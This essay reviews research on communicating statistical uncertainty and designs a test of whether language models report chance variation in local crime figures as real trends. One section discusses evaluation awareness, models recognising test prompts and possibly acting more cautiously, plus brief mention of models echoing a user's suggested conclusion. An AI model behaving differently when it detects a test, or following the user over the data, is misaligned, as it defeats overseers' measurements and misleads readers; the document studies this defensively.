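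*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review, notes that error bars can draw too much attention to the values inside the bar. It also cites evidence that 95% confidence intervals for an average mislead people more than 95% prediction intervals, which show where individual outcomes are likely to fall. An average from a large sample has a narrow confidence interval even if individual outcomes vary widely, so a small difference can look decisive. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four kinds of display with and without marked averages, and found that adding the averages had small biasing effects. People may judge by the distance between two averages and overlook the uncertainty.

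In the experiment closest to local statistics, *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots*, Anell, Hagberg and colleagues randomly assigned health care decision-makers to see four measures of cancer care in one format or the other. For each of 12 to 16 hospitals, participants could recommend no action, a request for more information, or an intervention. Those who saw league tables tended to recommend more actions. Funnel plots may have discouraged people from reacting to noise, but fewer actions could also mean missing a hospital with a real problem. The formats differed in how well people identified the hospitals that needed attention and in how well they left the others alone, so the better choice depends on the purpose.

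### When an AI system states the uncertainty

Research on AI advice has found some of the same reactions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which hedged answers made users less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. This resembles the effect of the vague sentence about unemployment, which lowered trust whether the figure was precise or not. The paper also describes another experiment, in which users followed advice more often when the AI displayed high rather than low confidence. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases in which the AI was unsure were also hard for them.

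Leaving out hedges is also risky. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on models that sound more certain than they should. It also cites a study in which a medium level of stated uncertainty increased trust. Neither van der Bles and colleagues nor Kerr and colleagues found such an increase with official figures. Research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) suggests that citations can also raise trust, even when the source gives weak support. A report that links every burglary figure to the police data might therefore make an unsupported trend more convincing.

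These studies mostly concern a model's confidence in its own answer, which is different from random variation in the data. A model can have high confidence that burglaries went from 12 to 18 and still have little evidence that the risk rose. If it writes "burglary may have risen", readers can't tell whether the model has low confidence in the counts or the counts are too small to show a trend. *U-Lens* (2026) asked 12 people to highlight passages that seemed uncertain in long AI answers and explain why, a method that could reveal this confusion. No published experiment appears to have tested how readers interpret an AI-written report on noisy local figures.

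### From national figures to local ones

The findings on trust probably apply to local figures, since they were similar for figures on tigers, unemployment and migration, and broadly similar across 12 countries. Publishers have little reason to fear that giving a range after an estimate will damage their reputation, so this fear is a weak excuse for newspapers that remove intervals from school league tables. There is no support for relying on words like "estimated" or "around" to convey uncertainty.

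It is much less clear that a range would stop readers from believing in a false local trend. The uncertainty in a small town's figures is often large, but readers seem to respond only weakly to the width of a range. They may also explain a local rise by something they know about, such as a burglary on their street, while they have no such explanation for a change in GDP.

The experiments mainly used figures that readers could recognise as estimates, such as the number of tigers in India. A local count looks exact, so "18 burglaries (range 10 to 26)" would confuse readers unless the writer explained that the range describes the underlying rate.

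A sentence about what chance alone could produce avoids the problem: "With 12 burglaries last year, anything from 5 to 23 this year could be random variation." It puts the idea behind the simulated jobs reports in plain words and gives readers a range to compare the 18 with. It is also more specific than "could be somewhat higher or lower", so it may not reduce trust as that wording did. But none of these experiments tested such a sentence. A useful test would give people differently worded reports about the same town, then ask whether they thought the risk of burglary had risen and whether the council should spend money on it.

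## How to test a model on local statistics

A newsroom, statistics office or AI laboratory could directly test whether language models report noise in local statistics as real trends. The tester would give a model tables with known underlying rates, ask for a short report on each table, and count the claims that the rates contradict. Researchers have used these methods separately, but nobody has tried the whole design. The results in the worked examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

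### Tables with known rates

The test uses the real populations of about 200 areas, because equal populations would make the task much easier. Each area gets an underlying burglary rate, and these rates differ about as much as they do in real data. Multiplying an area's rate by its population gives the expected count for each of ten years, and a random-number generator draws the recorded count around it. In a null table, every area keeps the same underlying rate for all ten years, so any claim that burglary has risen or fallen somewhere is false. The rates still differ between areas, so a claim that one town has a higher rate than another needs checking against their underlying rates.

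The simulated counts should vary more than the Poisson distribution implies, as real crime counts often do. If the variance is 1.5 times the expected count, a z-test with the usual threshold of 1.96 flags about 11% of unchanged areas instead of 5%. The tester can correct this by raising the threshold to 1.96 × √1.5 = 2.4.

Other tables need to contain real changes, or a model that never reported a change would get a perfect score. The tester raises or lowers the rate in some areas by a known amount in the final year. The table shows roughly how often a z-test with a threshold of 1.96 would detect a rise, assuming Poisson counts and 1.2 burglaries per 1,000 people.

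| Population | Expected burglaries | 20% rise | 50% rise | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 7% | 20% | 52% |
| 50,000 | 60 | 18% | 69% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 120 | 32% | 93% | Almost 100% |

The test should include changes that range from hard to detect to obvious. With only 50% rises in small towns, every careful writer would seem to miss real changes, while a test of only doublings in cities would be too easy. The tester must also decide in advance the smallest real change that matters. When Rewolinski and colleagues compared real data with data containing a trivial effect instead of none, two of the five datasets that had passed their checks no longer passed.

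### Real tables with the years shuffled

Simulated data can be too tidy, so the test should also include real tables with the years in random order. Shuffling the years keeps the odd values and uneven spread of real figures but removes any lasting trend. Each area's count has to stay paired with its population for that year. Shuffling every column independently, as Rewolinski and colleagues did, would match some villages' populations with a city's burglary counts.

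Shuffled tables still contain many results that look newsworthy. In a ten-year table of burglary rates for 200 areas, about 20 areas will have their highest rate in the latest year by chance. About eight will show a rise in each of the last three years, because only one of the 24 possible orders of four different values rises at every step. "Burglary at a ten-year high" would be true of all 20 areas, but a claim that burglary was trending upward would be false.

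Shuffling works less well for claims that compare two particular years. If burglary in a town really doubled over the decade, some of the shuffled years still have a higher underlying rate than others, so a report that the risk rose between two of them could be correct. Shuffled tables should therefore test only claims about longer trends, while simulated tables can test both.

The tester should also decide whether to shuffle each area's figures separately or use the same order for every area. Using the same order keeps the effects of a shared event, such as a lockdown, in one column, which makes the table look more realistic. But one unlucky order can then create an apparent trend across the whole table.

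A model may also recognise the data. Liu found that Claude Opus 5.5 could recall some historical investment returns without any tools. He had disguised his simulated series by rescaling them and sometimes reversing their signs. Changing the place names and multiplying every population and count by the same factor would hide a real table, but the factor must be close to 1, because doubling all the counts, for example, would make the noise look too large for counts of that size.

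### Changing one condition at a time

The model writes a report from each table under a baseline prompt, then again with one condition changed.

| Condition | Baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Margins of error | Not supplied | Supplied, with the confidence level |
| Request | "Write 150 words on burglary in this town" | "on the recent rise in burglary", or "on how stable burglary has been" |
| "No clear change" | Not mentioned | Explicitly allowed |
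| Code | Not available | Available |
| Data | One area, picked at random | The whole table |

Most of these changes come from earlier experiments, such as the sentence that allowed "random" as an answer in *The Idola Tribus of AI*. The model should be tested with and without code, because code allows both significance tests and the kind of search that He and colleagues studied. The requests should lean both ways, as they did in Rewolinski and colleagues' tests, with some suggesting a trend and others suggesting stability. A model that finds stability whenever the user suggests it is also following the user instead of the data.

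An eighth condition should include the margins, the code and permission to report no clear change together, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. With 200 null tables and 200 containing real changes, each model writes 3,200 reports, one per table under each condition.

Using the same tables in every condition makes differences easier to detect. Suppose 60 of the 200 null tables produce a false trend at baseline and 40 do when margins are supplied. Two separate sets of tables would give a z of 2.3 for this difference. If the tables are the same, and 30 lose their false trend while 10 gain one, McNemar's test uses only the tables that changed:

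z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2.

Liu's experiment had an even clearer pattern. When he added the 5% rule, 100 of the agents' decisions on null samples switched from claiming success to not claiming it, and none switched the other way.

Giving a model the whole table instead of one area lengthens the prompt and also creates more chances to mistake random variation for a trend. In a table of 200 areas where nothing has really changed, a z-test at 1.96 flags about 10, so almost every such table contains at least one apparent trend. Some increase in false trends is therefore expected, and a fair test compares the model with a rule that corrects for 200 tests.

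### Splitting a report into claims

A report can contain correct arithmetic, a false trend and an invented cause, so each claim needs to be graded separately. Suppose the model is given a table showing that burglaries in the town of Ashby rose from 12 to 18, while nearby Norwell, which has the same population, had 14. Ashby's underlying rate did not change, and Norwell's is slightly higher than Ashby's. The model's report might contain these four claims, one for each kind of sentence described earlier.

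| Claim | Kind | What the tester knows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries rose from 12 to 18. | Arithmetic | The counts match. | Correct |
| Ashby is becoming less safe. | Trend | The rate was the same in both years. | False trend |
| Ashby has a worse burglary problem than Norwell. | Difference | Norwell has the higher rate. | False difference |
| Police staff cuts may be to blame. | Cause | The table has no data on staffing. | Invented cause |

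Existing guidelines for checking text written from tables need some adapting. *FreshTab* (2025) has annotators highlight errors and label them incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. "Ashby is becoming less safe" contradicts nothing in the table, so an annotator without the underlying rate might mark it as misleading or not mark it at all. *FreshTab* also has annotators rate claims from "boring" to "insightful", regardless of any errors. In a noisy table, a false trend could easily seem more insightful than a correct statement that nothing clearly changed. A test that rewarded insight without checking the underlying rates could therefore favour models that report false trends.

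Some sentences are ambiguous, such as "Burglary jumped 50%", which could describe the counts or make a claim about risk. The tester can report two totals, one that includes only explicit claims about risk and another that also includes ambiguous sentences like this one. If the two totals lead to different conclusions about a model, the result depends more on its choice of verbs than on its reasoning. Highlighting the exact words, as both *FreshTab* and *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) do, makes it easy to review how each sentence was classified.

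### What to measure

The test needs four measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False-trend rate | The share of reports on null tables that assert at least one false change, difference or cause |
| Detection rate | The share of real changes that the model reports in the right direction |
| Invented-cause rate | The share of all reports that name a cause with no basis in the data, even after "may" |
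| Hedging gap | The share of chance changes the model hedges, minus the share of clear real changes it hedges |

The hedging gap measures how much more often a model hedges chance changes than clear real ones. A model that hedges 70% of chance changes and 20% of clear real ones has a gap of 50 points. A model that hedges everything or nothing has a gap of zero. A hedged trend such as "burglary may be rising" counts toward the gap but not the false-trend rate. The tester should also publish how often hedged trends appear in reports on null tables.

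Suppose 60 of 200 independently simulated null tables produce a report with a false trend. The false-trend rate is 30%, and its 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with p = 0.3, n = 200 and z = 1.96. This gives 24% to 37%. The Wilson interval also works when there are very few errors, whereas the simpler p ± 1.96 standard errors has no width at all when the count is zero. With the 5% rule, GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claims in Liu's 110 null samples, and the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3%.

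### Reports from one shared table

Having the model write a report on each of the 200 areas in a single simulated table would not give 200 independent pieces of evidence, although it would take less work than simulating many tables. If random variation happens to raise the total for the whole region, the model may describe many of the towns as part of a regional increase. The reports also share neighbours, averages and rankings.

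If reports from the same table have a correlation of ρ and each table supplies m of them, the variance of the false-trend rate is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten tables, 20 reports from each and a ρ of 0.2, this is

1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8.

The 200 reports then carry as much information as about 42 independent ones, and the interval around 30% widens from 24–37% to about 18–45%. A tester with only one table cannot estimate this extra uncertainty, because that requires measuring how much the rate varies between tables.

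Results in language model evaluations are often correlated, for example when several questions concern the same passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. These can be more than three times as large as the standard errors people usually report, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing evaluation results. But clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual approximations fail in small evaluations, including clustered ones. Having the model write one report for each of 200 separate tables avoids the difficulty, and simulated tables cost almost nothing.

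Testing several models also creates a multiple-comparisons problem. *evalci* re-analyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant after correction, so some differences in a ranking by false-trend rate could also be noise.

### A simple rule at the same false-trend rate

A false-trend rate of 30% is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is the z-test. Suppose the real changes are all 50% rises, spread equally over the three town sizes in the detection table above. With a threshold of 1.96, the test detects 61% of these rises and flags 5% of unchanged towns. A model that detects 75% of the rises with a false-trend rate of 30% finds more real changes than the test, but it also reports changes on much weaker evidence.

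As in Liu's matched comparisons, the tester can loosen the rule until its false-trend rate matches the model's. Lowering the threshold from 1.96 to 1.04 raises the rule's false-trend rate to 30% and its detection rate to about 81%. At that false-trend rate, the model detects slightly fewer real trends than the rule, although it detected more than the rule did at the 1.96 threshold.

A template that prints a fixed sentence for each outcome of the z-test has the same error rates as the rule and never adds a made-up cause. This template is the most useful comparison for a newsroom, which could use it instead of the model.

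### Why a model that always hedges must not win

A model could reach a false-trend rate of zero by ending every report with "this may be due to chance", so the scoring has to penalize missed real changes as well as false trends.

In *Odds and Insights* (2024), Sarma, Pu and colleagues faced the same problem when they asked people which sales regions of an imaginary company were profitable. Participants won 50 points for marking a profitable region as profitable and lost 150 for marking an unprofitable one. They won 10 points for leaving an unprofitable region unmarked and lost 40 for leaving a profitable one unmarked. The researchers used simulation to choose these amounts so that a participant who never marked a region would score worse than one who followed a good statistical procedure.

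The same points can score local reports, with a changed town in place of a profitable region. If 30% of towns have really changed, as 30% of the regions were profitable, a writer with false-trend rate f and detection rate d averages

0.7 × [10(1 − f) − 150f] + 0.3 × [50d − 40(1 − d)] = 27d − 112f − 5

points per town.

| Writer | False-trend rate | Detection rate | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
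| z-test at 1.96 | 5% | 61% | +6 |
| Always hedges | 0% | 0% | −5 |
| z-test at 1.04 | 30% | 81% | −17 |
| Model in the example | 30% | 75% | −18 |

The model that always hedges scores below the careful rule but above the careless writers. With these points, a writer does better than constant hedging only if its detection rate is more than about four times its false-trend rate. The points reflect a judgement about how much each kind of error matters, and other users could reasonably judge differently. A false trend matters less to a police analyst who can check it with one phone call than to a newspaper that prints it. The tester should therefore publish both rates so that users can apply their own weights.

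### Comparing the model with people

A fair comparison should include human writers too. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), people explored charts of simulated data and reported what they found. More than 60% of their findings were false. That figure can't be compared directly with a model's false-trend rate of 30%, because it is the share of people's claims that were false and depends on how many real patterns the data contained.

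Sarma and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which 180 people each judged panels of 12, 16 or 20 regions. Among those who saw confidence intervals, about 14% of all decisions were false positives, or roughly 20% of the unprofitable regions. That share hardly changed with the number of regions, although a correction for multiple comparisons would have become stricter as regions were added. People who saw only the data points did worse than an uncorrected test.

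Reporters should receive the same tables, requests and word limit as the model. Twenty reporters could write ten reports each, but the tester would have to treat reports by the same person as correlated. The tester can adjust a rule's threshold but not a reporter's, so the simplest method is to set the rule to match the reporters' false-trend rate, then set it separately to match the model's. If the reporters detect five percentage points more of the real trends than the rule matched to them, and the model detects six points fewer than the rule matched to it, the reporters are better at separating signal from noise, regardless of which makes more claims.

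A test can also compare how much the model's answers vary with how much people's answers do. Rewolinski and colleagues found that 76% of 29 human analyses leaned toward yes on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, compared with 86% of analyses by a GPT-5.2 agent. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no. A newsroom that replaces many reporters with one model could therefore make fewer kinds of mistakes but repeat each one in more towns.

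### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Reading 3,200 reports by hand is slow, so most testers will use a language model as the judge. The judge should record only which area each sentence is about, whether it reports a change, and in which direction. Code then compares that record with the known rates.

The judge will still make mistakes, and they do not cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction that dates from 1978. Let p be the share of reports that the judge marks as containing a false trend. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real false trends that it catches, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of sound reports that it passes. Then

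corrected rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If the judge marks 82 of 200 reports (41%) as false trends, catches 90% of false trends and passes 80% of sound reports, the corrected rate is (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 30%. The uncorrected rate is too high because the judge wrongly marks a fifth of the sound reports.

People have to label some reports to estimate q₀ and q₁, and this adds uncertainty. With 30 labelled reports of each kind, Lee and colleagues' interval for the corrected rate runs from about 8% to 47%. With 150 of each, it runs from 18% to 42%, still wider than the 24% to 37% interval from people reading all 200 reports without error. Using a judge therefore saves little work on 200 reports but may save a lot on 3,200. Most of the extra uncertainty in this example comes from the sound reports, and Lee and colleagues recommend labelling more of whichever kind adds the most uncertainty.

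A judge's scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated biased judges and tested their raw scores for differences that did not exist. For yes-or-no labels, one judge with a kappa of 0.81, often called "almost perfect" agreement, produced false positives about 37% of the time. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, picked at random, and sets a minimum of 15. He also warns against using the same reports to adjust the judge's prompt and to measure its errors, since this would make the judge seem more accurate than it is.

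The judge's accuracy may also differ between models and prompts. For example, a judge that classifies blunt claims such as "burglary is soaring" accurately may make more errors on reports from a model that hedges heavily. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that testers can reuse the correction above for a new model only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It is safer to label some reports from every model and condition.

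### Repeated runs

The same model can report a trend in one run and not in the next. In Liu's experiment, variation between runs on the same data made up 26% of the variance in Opus's decisions, 41% in Sol's and 46% in Terra's. Rewolinski and colleagues found that five runs were enough to classify most of their 11 datasets, but the three most ambiguous needed far more. A single run could have produced a "yes" for any of the 11, including the six that failed at least one of the researchers' checks.

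Testing more tables still improves the estimate more than repeating runs on the same ones. Suppose the false-trend rate is 30% and the model is as inconsistent as Terra. One report on each of 200 tables gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, and five reports on each reduce it only to 2.6. One report on each of 1,000 different tables reduces it to 1.4. The tester could repeat perhaps 40 tables a few times to measure consistency and use the remaining runs on new tables.

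### Prompts that look like a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models, when asked, can tell test conversations from real use much more accurately than chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models also make this distinction internally. A simple classifier separated the two kinds of prompt from the models' internal activity with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

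It is unclear how much recognising a test affects a model's statistical caution. Most of the research concerns safety-related behaviour, where the effects differ between models in both size and direction, and one study of open-weight models found at most small effects on their answers. But a table of "Area 1" to "Area 200" with a request to "identify any real trends" looks like a test, and a model might be more careful with it than with a reporter's hurried message.

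Testers can reduce the risk that the model recognises the test by copying the layout of real official spreadsheets and the wording of requests that journalists have sent. They should use many versions of the request, because a model may recognise a test from one prompt but not from another. Asking the model afterwards whether the request looked like a test is a weaker check, since its answer does not show what it recognised while writing.

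### Checking claims against later data

The last part of the test uses real tables in their true order. Nobody knows the underlying rates, but testers can use later figures to check whether a reported trend lasted. The tables should contain only data published after the model's training ended. Otherwise, its training data may include the outcome.

If a model reports a rise in burglary from one year to the next, the third year should be compared with the average of several years before the first. A town whose underlying rate hasn't changed will be above that average only about half the time. Comparing the third year with the first is misleading, because towns that record a large rise by chance tend to have had an unusually low first year. Among the 300 towns that each expect 12 burglaries every year, about 80% of those that record a rise of at least half by chance will have more burglaries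 in the third year than in the first.

Suppose 65% of the towns with a reported rise are above their earlier average a year later, compared with 50% of similar towns for which the model reported nothing. If every real rise lasted, the share of reported rises that were real would be

(0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 30%.

The share would be higher if some real rises faded within the year. The comparison towns are necessary because burglary may have risen across the whole country.

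Testers can also check a model's claims about survey estimates against fuller counts that arrive later. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates each state's employment from a monthly survey of employers. It later revises the estimates using near-complete counts, mainly from unemployment insurance records, which the St. Louis Fed says arrive about six months late. BLS reports that the revisions for September 2025 averaged 0.9% across the states, up or down. A revision of that size could turn a reported 0.5% rise in a state's employment into a fall. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (State and Area)* puts the average preliminary revision for March 2026 at 0.4%. The tester would give the model the original estimates and count how many of the rises and falls it reports remain after the revision. Some claims will fail because of problems other than sampling error,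 such as the modelling of new and closed businesses, so a failed claim does not by itself show that the model misread noise.

Population figures need similar care, because they are the denominators of local rates. ONS (2023) compared its mid-2021 population estimates based on the 2021 census with those rolled forward from the previous year. The two differed by less than 5% in 89% of local authorities in England and Wales, but by 25% in Camden, in London. Switching from one series to the other could change Camden's burglary rate by a fifth or more even if the number of burglaries stayed the same. Testers should exclude such switches from the later-data check, or deliberately include a few to test whether the model detects them.

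## What automated reporting should be required to say

Statistical offices and newsrooms already have rules against reporting chance differences as real ones. Most are meant for human writers, but many would work just as well for software.

### Rules already in force

The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) requires government departments and other producers of official statistics to explain the quality of their figures prominently and "communicate the uncertainty in estimates". Under a separate set of standards for press releases, speeches and social media posts, all public bodies should avoid cherry-picking figures or "placing undue certainty" on them. A department that published a model-written press release would still have to meet these standards. Newspapers and AI companies can follow the Code voluntarily.

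Even official producers of statistics don't always comply. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Public confidence and use of statistics* describes some improvement over the past year in how they explain uncertainty, but concludes that "practice remains inconsistent".

The Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018) gives UK producers more practical advice. It warns that phrases such as "exercise caution" are not enough, because they don't help readers understand how they can use the numbers. One of its model texts concerns road deaths in Great Britain, which fell from 1,799 to 1,710. The formula used for the burglaries gives 89/√3,509 ≈ 1.5, so the text is right that the fall was not statistically significant. But it also calls natural variation the "likely" explanation, which goes too far, because the test shows only that chance could explain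 the fall.

The US Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard E2* is stricter than the UK guidance. Results that are not significant "must not be discussed in a manner that implies they are significant". The rule covers news releases and binds contractors as well as employees, so it would presumably apply to a contractor who used a language model. The Bureau also forbids its writers to say that two underlying rates are equal when the estimates come from a sample. The UK guidance recommends "broadly stable" for a change that is not significant. The American rule is safer, because many readers will take "broadly stable" as evidence that nothing changed.

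Two exceptions in the Bureau's rule could cause problems for automated reports. The rule lets writers use a footnote to warn that a change is not significant, and software can easily lose the footnote when it copies the sentence. It also exempts most news releases about people and households from printing margins of error beside their main figures.

News organisations have similar rules for their own staff. The Associated Press (AP) describes a candidate as leading only if the lead is more than twice the poll's margin of error, according to its article *Will the polls be right in 2024?* (2024), published by ABC News. The BBC's *Guidance* (2025) requires graphics to show the margin of error if a result falls within it. Research Live's *Quick polling guide published for journalists* reports that Impress, a UK press regulator, and the Market Research Society advise journalists not to report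 poll changes that are not significant.

Software that uses the AP's rule should adjust it first. Pew Research Center explains that the margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice the margin for one of them, because they compete for the same voters. For independent surveys in two different years, the margin for the change is only about 1.4 (√2) times the margin for one survey. With 95% margins, applying the AP's rule to that change would require a z of 2 × 1.96/√2 ≈ 2.8, which would miss many real changes.

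Written rules also don't guarantee good reporting. Lumley (2016) quotes a review of the BBC's statistics that found "a tendency to focus on change", including in unemployment figures. Three years later, every version of the article in the BBC website experiment still reported a rise that the data did not establish.

### What software should calculate

Eight requirements for automated reports follow from these rules and from the errors described earlier. Three concern the work behind the text, and five concern what readers see.

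Ordinary code should compare the figures before the model writes anything. Code reaches the same result every time it runs on the same data, whereas the agents in Liu's experiment sometimes reached different verdicts. A statistician still has to choose the test and allow for counts that vary more than the Poisson distribution implies. The code should then check the draft, because a model told "no clear change" could still write that burglary is surging. The explanation of the test is also better as fixed text, because even official explanations can be wrong. The Census Bureau tutorial for its testing spreadsheet explains a significant result as less than a 10% chance that the difference "occurred randomly". The correct meaning is that a difference this large would occur less than 10% of the time if the true values were equal.

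The code must also correct for the number of areas it searched, including those that never appear in the story. The U.S. Census Bureau handbook for journalists quotes a *Los Angeles Times* reporter who recommends looking for unusual places because "outliers are easy to find". They are easy to find partly because chance produces many of them. The size of the correction depends on the story. A report on the largest rise among 300 towns involves 300 comparisons. If every town gets a burglary story regardless of its figures, each story needs only one test, although some will still report a false change.

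The Bonferroni correction is very strict for long lists. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is milder and limits the expected share of false changes among those reported. To keep that share at or below 10% in independent tests of 300 towns, the code sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.10/300, then reports that change and every change with a smaller p-value. The code would report the tenth change on the list even if its p-value were as high as 0.0033, whereas a 5% Bonferroni correction sets a limit of 0.00017 for every town.

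Finally, the publisher should keep a record of the test behind each claim. The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard E1* requires its staff to keep whatever others would need to repeat an analysis, such as the code and data. For automated news, the record should also contain the number of comparisons, the version of the model and the published sentence. With these records, the publisher can find every story that used the burglary figures if the police later revise them.

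### What readers should see

A report should give the count as well as the percentage. *Section 11*, the BBC's editorial guidelines on statistics, gives the example of a rare crime that rises by 300%, from three cases to twelve. The count shows that the crime is still rare, but it doesn't replace a test. By the coin-toss method, the rise from three to twelve has an exact p-value of 0.035, so it is better evidence of a change than the 50% rise from 12 to 18, even though the counts are smaller.

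Several years of figures show how much a count normally moves. The Government Statistical Service suggests giving about five years of figures and describing the typical change. More years also make the test more sensitive. In a small town, the chance of detecting a real 50% rise increases from about 20% to roughly 25% if the latest count is compared with the average of the previous four years and the underlying rate was steady over those years. The starting year should be chosen in advance, since the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS guide to statistics on social media* warns that a starting point can be unrepresentative by chance.

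The report should state the uncertainty of any change or rank it mentions, because a margin of error for the latest figure doesn't show whether that figure has changed. For ranks, the code can estimate the uncertainty with the simulation that Marshall and Spiegelhalter applied to fertility clinics. The report should omit a town's rank if the town could plausibly be anywhere from 40th to 210th.

An automated report should not give a cause for a change without separate evidence for that cause. The BBC's guidelines advise against reporting more than a correlation if nothing else supports a causal link, unless there is an editorial reason to do so. A report that attributes a change to dimmed street lights would need evidence such as a comparison with similar streets where the lights stayed bright. If a police chief offers an explanation for a rise that could be due to chance, the report can quote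 the chief but should also say that chance could explain the rise.

Publishers should also accept "no clear change" as a complete story. A system that must write a headline about change for every town will produce false headlines, however carefully the code tests the figures.

### The burglary story rewritten

Suppose a model writes this about the town of Ashby, which has 10,000 people:

> Burglary surged by 50% in Ashby last year, making it one of the county's worst-hit towns. The increase came after the council dimmed the street lights, and residents now face a growing risk of break-ins.

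Suppose also that the three earlier counts were 15, 11 and 16. A version that meets the requirements could read:

> Police recorded 18 burglaries in Ashby last year, compared with 12 the year before. After a year with 12, a count anywhere from 5 to 23 could be due to random variation alone, so these figures do not show whether the risk of burglary has changed. In the three years before those two, police recorded 15, 11 and 16.

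The new version drops the percentage because readers can see both counts, and it drops the rank because nobody tested it. It also leaves out the street lights. If residents were already blaming the lights, the story could add that the burglary figures aren't enough to tell whether the lights were the cause. The publisher would store a record like this one.

| Claim | Record |
|---|---|
| 18 burglaries, compared with 12 | Police file, date of release, area boundaries |
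| 5 to 23 could be random variation | z-test, 95% level, Poisson counts, one comparison |
| Unclear whether the risk has changed | Exact p-value 0.36; 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.68 to 3.4 |
| Earlier counts of 15, 11 and 16 | Same source, with no known change in recording |

### Objections to a strict threshold

A significance threshold reduces evidence of varying strength to a yes or a no. The BBC's guidance uses the example of unemployment falling by 79,000 with a margin of error of 81,000, and calls a statistically insignificant figure "practically meaningless". If that is a 95% margin, the p-value is 0.056. With the same margin, a fall of 82,000 would have a p-value of 0.047 and count as significant, although the evidence would be almost the same.

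Whether a difference is statistically significant also depends on the confidence level. In the Census Bureau's tutorial, the child poverty rate in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, is statistically different from the rates in all but three of the state's other counties at the 90% level. At the 99% level, with the same data, it is statistically different from the rates in all but eight.

Graded wording avoids a single cutoff. The Bureau's standard for analysis calls p-values below 0.01 strong evidence, those from 0.01 to 0.05 moderate evidence and those from 0.05 to 0.10 weak evidence. The table uses the z formula to apply these grades to a town that had 12 burglaries the year before.

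| Burglaries this year | Evidence of a rise | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 21 | Very weak or none | "no clear change" |
| 22 or 23 | Weak | "a possible rise, though chance could explain it" |
| 24 to 28 | Moderate | "some evidence that the risk has risen" |
| 29 or more | Strong | "strong evidence that the risk has risen" |

The boundaries between grades still matter. *AP Stylebook on polls and surveys*, an older version of the agency's rules, allowed "apparently leading" for a lead of between one and two margins of error. When two candidates share nearly all the votes, a lead of one margin of error has a z of about 1. By the same standard, a reporter could write that burglary "apparently rose" from 12 to 18.

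Evidence grades also don't account for how often real changes occur. Suppose one town in ten has a real 50% rise and the other nine are unchanged. If a test at the 5% level detects 20% of real rises and reports a false rise in 2.5% of unchanged towns, it will find real rises in 0.1 × 20% = 2% of all towns and false rises in 0.9 × 2.5% ≈ 2.3%. About half of the reported rises will be false, even though each is graded as moderate or strong evidence.

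Small-area estimation can take this into account. Suppose the underlying yearly figure in towns like Ashby typically changes by about two burglaries, so the variance of real changes is 4. The variance of the chance error in Ashby's change is 30, so the observed rise of six burglaries gets a weight of 4/34, or about 0.12. The best estimate is a rise of 0.12 × 6 ≈ 0.7 burglaries, with a 65% probability that the risk rose at all. This is more informative than "no clear change", but it depends on the assumed variance. If real changes are typically twice as large, the estimate becomes a rise of about two burglaries, with a 74% probability that the risk rose. A newsroom could rarely estimate this variance well on its own, and the method would understate a sudden real rise in one unusual town.

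Graded wording therefore suits the text of most local stories, but headlines have no room for it, so a hard threshold suits them better. Small-area estimates are the best choice when a statistical office maintains the model and someone needs a best guess, for example to divide money between districts.

A more serious objection is that a cautious rule misses real deterioration. In a town of Ashby's size, one year of data is usually too little to detect a real 50% rise, and Liu's agents also detected far fewer real signals under the 5% rule. Waiting for more data helps only slowly. If the rate rises from 12 to 18 a year and stays there, comparing equal periods before and after the rise gives an average z of 1.9 after three years and 2.2 after four. Checking every year also adds comparisons, which the code has to count.

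Police should not wait that long. An analyst can use a lower threshold for private alerts and investigate each one, for example by checking whether the burglaries share a method or a street. A publisher can follow up the same alerts by phone before printing anything. The stricter standard should apply to the public claim that risk has risen. If the possible harm is severe, as with deaths at a hospital, a weaker signal may justify a story, provided the publisher describes the evidence as weak.

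A minimum count is simpler than any of these rules but discards useful information. *For Newsrooms* (2018), a copy of later AP guidance, tells journalists not to report poll results for subgroups of fewer than 100 people. An equivalent rule for crime might forbid any claim of change based on fewer than 20 cases. That rule would prevent a report of the false trend in Ashby, but also a report of the much better supported rise from three cases to twelve.

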